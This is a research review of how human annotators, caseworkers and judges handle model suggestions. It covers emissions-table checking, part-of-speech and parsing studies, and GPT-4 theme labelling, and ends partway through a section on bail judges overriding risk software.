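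Reviewers' accuracy relative to the AI's affects both what they do and how much harm it causes. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants feedback on five practice rounds. Those who got every round wrong later switched their answers on more than 25% of AI suggestions, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This difference is sensible, but it depends on people knowing how accurate they are, and annotators who never learn which of their labels were wrong have less information for judging that.

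People who cannot verify a suggestion have less reason to reject it, whether it is right or wrong. In the nine-country experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. A task that is hard to check may therefore produce more undercorrections and fewer overcorrections, even with the same reviewers and model.

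Prior beliefs influence how people respond to both a model's labels and information about the model. When Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested, participants with above-average trust in AI became substantially more likely to switch. The description had less effect on those with below-average trust. Telling a team that its classifier has performed well in tests could therefore lead trusting reviewers to accept more wrong labels, while doing little to stop sceptical reviewers from changing correct ones.

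## Do annotators catch a model's mistakes when there is a right answer?

In their greenhouse-gas experiment, Beck and colleagues used tables for which experts had already established the right figures, so the researchers could count every wrong figure people accepted and every right one they rejected.

### Ten tables of emissions

The 2,784 participants were US crowdworkers on Prolific, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from elsewhere in its value chain. The rules appeared below every table and required, for instance, that a figure cover the whole company and be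 an absolute amount in tonnes.

No AI took part. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. They then assigned participants at random to one of eight groups, which combined three conditions:

- **Correction:** half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half only had to reject it.
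- **First impressions:** the first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- **Bonus:** half the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The other seven tables were the same for everyone and came in random order. Four had wrong figures and three had right ones. Only these seven counted towards the error rates.

### Which mistakes people caught

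| What was wrong with the figure | Share of checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that did not meet the definitions | 31% |

Participants only had to compare two numbers to catch altered digits. They had to find the right row and column to catch a value from the wrong cell, and most did. They had to apply the rules to catch the definitional error, and having those rules on the screen was not enough to ensure that they caught it.

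Random guessing would have caught half the errors, so the 31% catch rate suggests that something misled participants. A shared misunderstanding of the definitions explains both this result and the one for the BlackBerry table, where only 21% accepted a correct figure, because it can lead people to misjudge correct figures as well as wrong ones. The AI's supposed authority might explain the missed errors, but it would have made participants more likely to accept the correct BlackBerry figure.

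The 31% also seems to rest on a single table. Only two of the ten tables, the BlackBerry table and one from the airline JetBlue, had very low accuracy. The figure is therefore better read as an example of how badly review can fail than as an estimate for definitional errors in general.

If the four wrong tables each contained a different error (digits, year, scope or definition), the undercorrection rate u was about 33%. Overall accuracy of about 67% then implies that the overcorrection rate o was also about 33%. But o is calculated from only three tables, and one badly understood table, the BlackBerry one, accounts for most of the mistaken rejections. Without it, o would have been about 10%.

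Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Speed mattered mainly for the fastest participants. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, divides participants into quarters by time spent. The three slower quarters had 42–48% lower odds of accepting a wrong figure than the fastest quarter. The slowest quarter was no better at catching wrong figures than the second-slowest, and both rejected more right figures than the fastest did.

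### When rejecting a label takes extra work

Participants who had to type a corrected value rejected fewer figures. Beck and colleagues present this as a harm in their abstract, because people accepted more wrong suggestions. The version published in *Harvard Data Science Review* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) keeps that emphasis.

But participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% versus 66%), but Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for factors such as age, attitudes and time spent.

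The dissertation's regression table shows a clear fall in mistaken rejections, but the rise in accepted errors could be due to chance. Both estimates apply only to people who had no bonus offer and saw three right figures first. Averaging the estimates over all four combinations of bonus and first impressions gives about 24% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure and 28% lower odds of rejecting a right one. If both error rates started at 33%, the rate of accepting wrong figures would rise to about 38% and the rate of rejecting right ones would fall to about 26%.

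These changes cancel out in the experiment because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, but they would not in a queue where the model is usually right. Among 1,000 labels of which 100 are wrong, the same changes would leave about 5 more of the model's errors in place but prevent about 61 mistaken overrides. The 61 figure is probably too high, since so many of the mistaken rejections came from one table. Even so, the requirement would reduce total errors in that queue if it lowered o by more than about half a percentage point.

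The accuracy figures measure only whether people accepted or rejected each suggestion, not whether the values they typed were right. Beck and colleagues suggest that teams worried about lost corrections could have one group judge the labels and another supply the replacements.

### First impressions and bonuses

Participants who began with three wrong figures rejected slightly more correct figures than other participants did, but the difference could have been chance, and their other results did not differ. If people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail, these participants should have rejected more of the later figures.

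This is some evidence against a strong reaction to early mistakes in label review, but the test was weak. Unlike the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, these participants never saw the right answers, so some may not have noticed all three errors. The groups' experiences also soon became similar, because those who began with three correct figures then encountered errors in four of the next seven tables. A brief loss of trust could have faded before the end, and the researchers couldn't check for one because their software hadn't recorded the order of the tables.

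Annotators sometimes adapt their correction effort to how good a tool's suggestions seem. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found this in *Pre-annotation Matters*, which compared three tools for marking grammar in an Alsatian dialect. Ten tables may have been too few for annotators to form this habit.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants may already have been trying hard, or may have thought the top 10% was out of reach. The bonus would also have done little to help participants who didn't understand the definitions.

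### Are sceptics better reviewers?

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. In the dissertation's analysis, participants with attitude scores at or above the median had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure than those below it, and about 11% lower odds of rejecting a right one.

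Participants already held these attitudes, so the link may reflect some other difference between them, although it remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The other 1,554 participants, who hadn't taken the survey, had results similar to those of the more favourable group. Beck and colleagues think these 1,554 best represent the people a project would normally recruit this way.

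The sceptics' higher accuracy also depends on how many suggestions were wrong. Suppose sceptics accept 33% of wrong labels and override 33% of correct ones. The dissertation's estimates would then imply that people with favourable attitudes accept about 40% of wrong labels and override about 30% of correct ones. With 100 wrong labels in 1,000, the sceptics would catch about 7 more errors but make about 23 more mistaken overrides. They would be more accurate overall only if more than about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

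### Suggestions compared with a blank form

Every participant in the emissions experiment saw suggestions, so the results can't show how much time the suggestions saved or whether people would have made the same mistakes without them. Older studies of linguistic annotation do include labels made without suggestions.

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) studied part-of-speech tagging, in which annotators mark each word as a noun, an adjective and so on. They trained eight versions of a tagging program on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators then tagged English news text, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a program's tags.

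One annotator took about 7.5 minutes to tag ten sentences from scratch and the other about 11.5, but both took about 2.5 minutes to correct the best program's tags. Only the worst program made correction significantly slower. Annotators worked about as fast with a program trained on just 50 sentences, which was 81.6% accurate, as with the best one.

Fort and Sagot's explanation is that correction involves two kinds of work:

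time = time to read the sentence + (number of wrong tags × time to fix each one)

Annotators spend the same time reading however good the tags are, so once errors are rare enough, reading takes up most of their time and a better program saves little more.

Accuracy depended on the annotator as well as the program. The researchers compared the results with the published tags for the same text.

| | From scratch | Correcting suggestions |
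|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, best program (96.4% accurate) | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 2, best program | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Annotator 1, weak program (81.6% accurate) | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2, weak program | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with either program. The more accurate one did about the same with the best program but got worse with the weak one, going from about 10 errors to 22 in a 523-word passage. Fort and Sagot thought the new errors were so obvious that they must have come from lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated more when working from scratch. Both had already tagged the same sentences from scratch, which should have made the second attempt easier.

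Both annotators still corrected most of the weak program's mistakes. The program mislabelled about 18% of words, while their corrected versions had errors in 4–5%, so they repaired roughly three quarters of its mistakes or more. With only two people and 25 sentences per comparison, the study is too small to show how common either annotator's pattern is.

The kinds of error also changed. The best program tended to mark past participles as adjectives, and each annotator left four such mistakes uncorrected. Annotator 1 had made none when working from scratch, so these probably came from the program. But Annotator 2 had made the same mistake about as often unaided. An error that the model often makes may therefore be the annotator's own, and only labels the same person made without seeing the model's output can show which it is.

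Fort and Sagot also summarise earlier work on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of tagged English text. In that 1993 project, tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's output and produced an error rate about 50% higher. But a 2009 study of labels for the meaning of sentences found no clear time saving, perhaps because annotators were already getting faster with practice.

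### Parser output as an anchor

Suggestions can also affect well-trained annotators on a harder task. In the parsing experiment by Berzak and colleagues, the five students had trained for two months and then annotated similar sentences for five months. They had to delete a # sign next to a word to approve its suggested analysis, so they couldn't accept a suggestion by doing nothing.

Their corrected labels still shifted towards the output of the parser they had been shown. The table gives the share of words for which a parser's output matched each set of finished labels. A match means that both gave the same answer for which other word the word depends on and how the two words are related.

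| How people produced the labels | Match with Turbo parser | Match with RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Correcting Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Correcting RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels made from scratch, but each scored higher than the other against corrected versions of its own output. If the corrections had only removed mistakes, each parser should have matched both sets of corrected labels about equally well.

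The effect on quality was modest. The from-scratch labels and the corrected Turbo labels differed on which word another word depended on in 444 of 6,979 cases. Judges preferred the from-scratch answer in 64% of those cases, a net advantage of about 124 words, or nearly 2 in 100. This may overstate the harm, because two people had worked on each from-scratch version and only one on each corrected version. But the extra person can't explain why the corrections favoured the parser that supplied the suggestions. Berzak and colleagues recorded no timings, so their experiment doesn't show how much extra annotation time a project would need to avoid this loss.

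### Clinical text and images

Annotators of clinical text often have to find the relevant words before labelling them, so they can make errors of omission. Fort and Sagot describe a 2009 study of named entities, such as people and organisations, in which pre-annotation kept annotators from noticing entities that the software hadn't marked. This problem wouldn't arise in part-of-speech tagging, where every word needs a tag.

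Time savings seem smaller in biomedical work than in tagging. In a 2008 experiment that Fort and Sagot summarise, people extracted facts about proteins from scientific papers. Perfect suggestions cut their time by more than a third, and imperfect ones by a little under a quarter. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that pre-annotation sped up the labelling of identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports, with little difference in quality. But the team first had to adapt its software to Australian records, and the time this took should be counted against the savings.

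Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013) tested whether pre-annotation helps or biases annotators who label clinical trial announcements, in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*. Beck and colleagues count this among the studies that suggest pre-annotation produces high-quality labels. However, such studies often rely on agreement between annotators, which can be inflated when annotators see the same suggestions.

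The number of corrections is also a poor measure of quality. In a project described in *MedLexSp*, software marked 56,343 medical terms in 1,200 Spanish texts, and human revision reduced the total to 46,699. Reviewers removed, for example, a separate label for "pain" inside the Spanish phrase for "headache", and labels that gave the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. The net drop of 17% shows that reviewers didn't simply accept every suggestion, but not how many wrong labels they left in place or how many right ones they removed.

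In image annotation, the time that suggested labels can save depends on what annotators have to produce. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, cite an older project in which drawing and checking a box around one object took 88 seconds on average, with a median of 42. Suggested boxes could save much of that time, but errors in them are harder to define than errors in a class label. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues note that teams spot missing annotations more easily than poor ones, such as loose boxes.

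Suppose a suggested box is the right size but sits 10% of its width too far to the left. The usual measure of fit divides the area the suggested and correct boxes share by the total area they cover, which here gives 90 ÷ 110, or 82%. If a reviewer accepts the box, a team that requires a fit of 75% will record a correct acceptance, while a team that requires 90% will record an undercorrection.

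## What do model suggestions do to labels that are matters of judgement?

Suppose a user tells a stranger, "People like you don't last long in this town." One reviewer sees a threat and another sees a rude remark, and the guidelines allow both readings. Posts like this have no answer key, so a team cannot sort the classifier's labels into right and wrong, and u and o are undefined. Researchers instead compare the labels people give with and without suggestions. A difference shows that the suggestions influenced people, but not whether the labels got worse.

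### The community-conversation experiment

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from two collections of recorded conversations. (The conference version's abstract gives 350.) In one collection, New Yorkers discussed vaccines and sources of help during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the other, people in Boston discussed problems in their communities, such as housing and street violence.

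The researchers took 200 quotations from each collection. For each quotation, annotators ticked every theme that applied, from a list of 20 themes for New York or 41 for Boston. Five people labelled each quotation in each condition, and a theme entered the final labels if at least three of them chose it. The New York quotations came in four versions:

- no suggestions
- a list headed "Suggested tags"
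- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- the suggested themes already highlighted on the form

GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. The researchers also repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and with GPT-4's suggestions for the Boston quotations. Both models are now old, and current ones might suggest better themes. The experiment is better evidence of how people treat plausible suggestions than of how well today's models label text.

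The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested themes the New York annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Highlighting them on the form produced the most unanimous choices. With Llama's suggestions, the majority chose 65% of the suggested themes.

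Telling people that the suggestions came from AI barely changed how helpful they found them. Anchoring could explain this at least as well as a special trust in machines could. But people who saw the unattributed list may have guessed that a model wrote it, or assumed that the researchers endorsed it.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quotation without suggestions, 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time.

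People who saw suggestions for the New York quotations felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better. They did about as well as people who didn't see suggestions on questions that tested their understanding. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed in a trial run, so these couldn't show whether people understood the ambiguous quotations any better.

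### A higher score for the same model

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 twice, using the majority labels as the correct answers each time. Their measure was F1, which combines two rates:

- precision = labels shared by the model and the standard ÷ all labels the model gave
- recall = labels shared by the model and the standard ÷ all labels in the standard
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

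F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York themes was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, although both models' answers stayed the same.

The theme "basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. It applies to people who weighed research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The counts of majority labels and the F1 scores below are published, and the other figures are calculated from them.

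| | Unaided labels | Labels made with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations to which the majority gave this theme | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's labels for this theme | 18 | 18 |
| Labels shared by GPT-4 and the majority | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 22% | 83% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

(An appendix table lists only 12 GPT-4 labels for this theme. That cannot be right if the other figures are, because F1 could then be no higher than 0.77 in the second column.)

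The extra labels would also change what an analyst concludes about vaccination. In the unaided labels, data was the rarest of three personal motives, well behind avoiding the virus (21 quotations) and getting back to normal (16). In the labels made with suggestions, it tied for second. A health department planning a campaign could reasonably decide to publish more statistics based on the labels made with suggestions, but the unaided labels would not support that decision.

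Suggestions changed the labels for some themes much more than others. GPT-4's F1 for "discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 both with and without suggestions, since people already largely agreed with it. Its F1 for "health education and support" rose from 0.20 without suggestions to 0.76 with them. An overall average can therefore hide a large change in the one theme an analyst cares about.

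### Experts, topic lists and warnings

Crowdworkers may defer because they know little about the subject. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts analysed hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and two started without one. The pair without the list agreed on 27 topics. The other pair agreed on 12, mostly by merging or deleting GPT-4's topics. Some of this difference may arise because the experts seem to have read different interviews.

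All four experts then agreed on a joint list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them, including policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it made up only about 6% of the material. People who start from a model's list can easily overlook important but rare topics.

Next, each expert assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in two new interviews, one with GPT-4's choices shown and one without. Agreement between the experts and GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and was higher with suggestions in all four interviews. Choi and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence for this difference, but they treated every paragraph as a separate observation in their test. The study had only four experts, so it is weak evidence of how much suggestions would affect experts in general.

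Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts worked much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. These averages leave out one expert whose work was interrupted. Suggestions may save more time on long interviews than on short quotations, where people can read the text and tick the boxes in under a minute.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether a warning would reduce the influence (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*). Six analysts read improvement plans written by school principals. One pair drew up topics unaided, one saw a language model's list of eight topics, and one saw the list with an instruction to be sceptical because it might anchor them. All six then assigned an agreed set of topics to new plans, working under each condition in turn.

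| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics on the pair's list | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Topics that overlapped with the model's list | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Agreement with the model when assigning topics | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning removed only about a ninth of the increase in agreement with the model. It may have come too late to do more, because analysts always worked first without suggestions, then with suggestions, and last with the warning. They were fastest at the end, which could be because they had had the most practice by then.

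Discussion seemed to help more. The six analysts' final list had 13 topics, including five that the model's list lacked, such as attendance and classroom environment. Akter and colleagues credit the discussion with adding detail that the model had missed. But the discussion included the pair who had worked unaided, and their list was the longest and most detailed. A group whose members had all started from the model's list might not have found those five topics.

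### Agreement about timing and agreement about meaning

Model suggestions may also change how labels combine, according to a Gothenburg study. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what made the situation better or worse. The annotators first worked without help, and then they corrected labels from a language model.

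The annotators agreed with each other much more in the second round, when they worked with the model's suggestions. They also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so a difference in the comments is unlikely to explain the change. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation erodes human subjectivity. Practice could also have contributed, since the round with suggestions always came second and the annotators may have developed shared habits by then.

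Suggestions had a milder effect in a small study of video, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026). Eighteen volunteers marked events in surveillance-style clips, named them and said whether they were normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips with a model's suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146.

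Annotators also agreed more with each other. Their average agreement score rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is identical labelling and about 0 is chance agreement. The researchers then separated disagreement about when an event happened from disagreement about what it was.

| Spread between annotators | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Start times of matched events (standard deviation) | 1.10 | 0.80 |
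| End times of matched events (standard deviation) | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Event names (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Normal or abnormal (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Entropy measures how widely the labels are spread, and is zero when everyone gives the same one. Suggestions brought people closer on timing but barely reduced the variety of their interpretations. Little is lost when a suggestion removes a one-second difference in where two people mark the end of the same fight. It would matter more if a suggestion removed a disagreement about whether it was a fight or a game.

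These annotators also changed the suggestions often. They accepted only 24% unchanged and switched between normal and abnormal in 32% of cases. But they never deleted a suggestion, so they may still have worked within the model's proposed structure.

Gutiérrez and colleagues found that labels made with and without suggestions matched a human consensus about equally well. But they built the consensus for each clip from all six people who labelled it, including those who saw suggestions. If the suggestions had shifted people's labels towards the model's, they would also have shifted the consensus, making the effect harder to detect.

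### When does a change count as distortion?

The answer depends on what the labels are meant to represent. If a project wants to know how people understand the remark about not lasting long in this town, the spread of their answers is the result. Suppose 40% of reviewers would call the remark a threat without a suggestion, a suggestion persuades 60% of those who would have disagreed with it, and five reviewers judge the post independently of one another.

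| Suggestion shown | Share who call it a threat | Chance that the majority says "threat" | Chance that all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 9% |
| "Not a threat" | 16% | 3% | 42% |
| "Threat" | 76% | 91% | 25% |

The suggestion now largely determines the final label. Even when the majority would have said "not a threat" anyway, the suggestion removes most of the evidence that many people saw a threat, so anyone who later uses the data will think the post was clearer than it was. A dataset that stores only majority labels doesn't show this loss.

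Minority readings matter most when they come from people with relevant experience. Someone who has received threats may recognise a veiled one that other reviewers miss. Disagreement can also show a team that its guidelines are vague. If model suggestions lead reviewers to agree before their differences are recorded, the team may never learn that they understand "threat" differently.

Other projects use labels to measure a concept defined in advance, so variety among annotators matters less to them. For these projects, the danger is that model suggestions change the concept. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have applied the theme "health education and support" in a different sense from the crowdworkers. If annotators adopt the model's sense, a chart of that theme will show a different concept under the same name, even if every label is defensible.

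Suggestions can also improve labels. An annotator with 20 boxes to consider can miss a theme that she would accept if someone pointed it out. Suppose a theme is present but easy to overlook, and each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing it unaided. At least three of the five will then notice it in 32% of cases. If a suggestion raises the share who choose it to 76%, the majority will record it in 91% of cases. These figures are the same as in the "Threat" row above, but here the suggestion has corrected an omission.

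The best argument for suggestions in tasks that call for judgement is that they can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and help them apply a long list of categories consistently. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) favour using models this way over letting them label alone. In the New York data, some of the 15 extra quotations about data may well contain evidence-based reasoning that the unaided annotators missed, but the counts alone cannot show how many.

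### Telling better labels from conformity

Better judgement and conformity to the model can each produce more agreement, more confidence and a higher F1, so these results don't show which is responsible. A test that distinguishes between them has to give people a chance to disagree with the model for good reasons.

One test is to show different people different plausible suggestions, as Berzak and colleagues did with two parsers. Schroeder and colleagues have the data for a similar test, because some annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw Llama's. Each model scored 0.79 against labels made with its own suggestions. If GPT-4 scored almost as well against labels made with Llama's suggestions, the suggestions might have helped both groups reach a shared understanding of the themes. If it scored much worse, the annotators were probably following whichever model they saw.

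Even a good result on that test would leave some doubt, because the two models' labels resemble each other, and both models can lead people to the same mistaken reading. Llama's F1 was 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model's score against the unaided annotators.

Judges who don't know how each label was made could provide more direct evidence by comparing the two sets of labels wherever they differ and pointing to the words that support each choice. For the New York quotations, the natural judges are the community workers who created the list of themes. If they mostly prefer the labels made with suggestions, the unaided annotators probably missed things. If they find both choices equally reasonable, the suggestions replaced one defensible reading with another.

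A second unaided panel would also help to interpret GPT-4's score of 0.47, because it would show how well one group of five people matches another. If the two unaided panels scored only 0.55 against each other, much of the reason for GPT-4's low score would be noise in the human labels. If they scored 0.85, people would share a reading that GPT-4's labels did not match, and the move towards its suggestions would be harder to defend.

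To find out whether minority readings survive a model's suggestions, researchers need to know who held them. They could first collect labels made without suggestions and look for disagreements that recur when the same people label similar items. A reviewer who misses a theme once has probably made a mistake, but one who consistently reads a certain kind of remark as a threat has a different view. Helpful suggestions would correct the mistakes and leave the consistent differences in place. If those differences disappeared with suggestions but returned when the same people worked without them, the reviewers would have followed the model without changing their minds.

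## What do reviewers do in working institutions?

Officials in courts and welfare agencies also review model output, but researchers cannot plant wrong labels in their cases because a mistake could put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. Most of the evidence therefore comes from accidents and administrative rules, such as a software fault, a cutoff in a risk score, or a computer system that could display scores only in the morning.

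### A fault in a child-welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. One model estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. Workers see a score from 1 to 20, which is the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the software marks the report "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

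The county later discovered that the software had calculated some scores from wrong data, for instance counting zero past events where the records showed some. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with those that correct data would have produced. Their sample of 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 included some from before the launch and excluded those the law required the county to investigate.

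The tool did change which reports workers investigated, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45% after the launch. Of the reports that would have been marked mandatory with correct data, they investigated 71% after the launch, up from 58%. They also often departed from the displayed score, and did so more often when it was wrong.

| What workers saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports marked mandatory | 66% |
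| Reports marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers coped better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. When a family belonged in the mandatory group, they were about as likely to investigate if the software displayed a score more than 12 points too low as if it displayed the right one. But they clearly discounted inflated scores only at the top of the scale. They investigated families wrongly marked mandatory about as often as they had investigated truly high-scoring families before the tool existed, so the false mark may have influenced them somewhat.

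De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could often tell when a score was wrong. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that workers judged each report mainly from the call and the family's records and gave the score limited weight. Even someone who never looked at the score would investigate more of the families it underrated, without noticing any error. The records on workers' screens were correct even when the software's inputs were wrong, like the gauges in the flight task, which were always right.

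The order of work may have helped too. Caseworkers in the county gathered information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). A supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the score and made the final decision.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, so a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the family. The services that families later received offer some outside support for the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county later provided services to more than half of those the software had underrated, compared with 15% of the others. But this comparison leaves out families the county didn't investigate.

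### What screeners did to racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool alone had decided whom to investigate, selecting every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent them corrected data, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues used to repeat the analysis for 35,697 children reported after the tool's launch (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022). The table shows the share of children investigated, with the last row calculated from the paper's counts of mandatory flags.

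| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Workers therefore reduced the disparity compared with an automated policy that the county never adopted, but the gap hardly changed from their own earlier decisions. Investigating only the mandatory reports would mean far fewer investigations than workers made, and the gap would still be larger than theirs, so the tool's larger gap isn't only due to the additional investigations that a cutoff of 15 would lead to.

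Rittenhouse (2026) studied the tool's introduction in the same county and found that it reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. So the tool may have made workers' decisions more equal even though it would have made less equal decisions by itself.

Interviews suggest how workers narrowed the gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. The model counted criminal history as a risk factor. If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, discounting those records narrows the gap, whether or not the worker intends it. A smaller gap is not necessarily better, though, because children in one group may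 need more protection.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were correct for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was more accurate. They also point out that, even with better data, the decision to investigate would still affect the outcome used to judge it.

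### The selective-labels problem

An institution learns what happened only in cases where its decision allowed the outcome to occur or brought it to light, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him. A child rarely enters foster care without an investigation, so if the county doesn't investigate a family, a prediction that the child will be placed in care will seldom be counted as correct, however dangerous the home.

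Suppose software recommends jailing 100 defendants until their trials. A judge jails 60 of them and releases 40. Of those released, 10 miss court or commit another crime and 30 do neither. The software was right about the 10 and wrong about the 30, but the judge's error rates also depend on what the other 60 would have done if released, which nobody knows.

| Jailed defendants who would have offended or missed court | Wrong recommendations accepted (u) | Right recommendations rejected (o) |
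|---|---|---|
| None of the 60 | 60 ÷ 90 = 67% | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |
| 30 of the 60 | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |
| All 60 | 0 ÷ 30 = 0% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |

Court records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the same records could come from a judge who jailed 60 harmless people or from one who jailed nobody without cause. Assuming that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones doesn't solve this problem, because the judge presumably jailed the people who worried her most. A model trained on the records would lack the same information.

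The problem also makes one kind of mistake harder to see than the other. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, no one can observe whether he would have committed a crime if released. If she releases a defendant against the software's advice and he commits a crime, the mistake is visible. An official who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become more cautious, even if caution is already causing most of the harm.

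Even a known outcome doesn't show whether a single override was sensible. A defendant with a 30% chance of missing court will usually turn up, so his appearance doesn't show that the estimate was too high. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of decisions.

### Bail judges who override the software

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to make that comparison for bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The software recommended jail in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because the software recommended release much more often, the numbers of overrides were similar, with about 9 lenient and 10 harsh ones per 100 cases.

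Judges still gave the software's recommendations some weight. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to jail.

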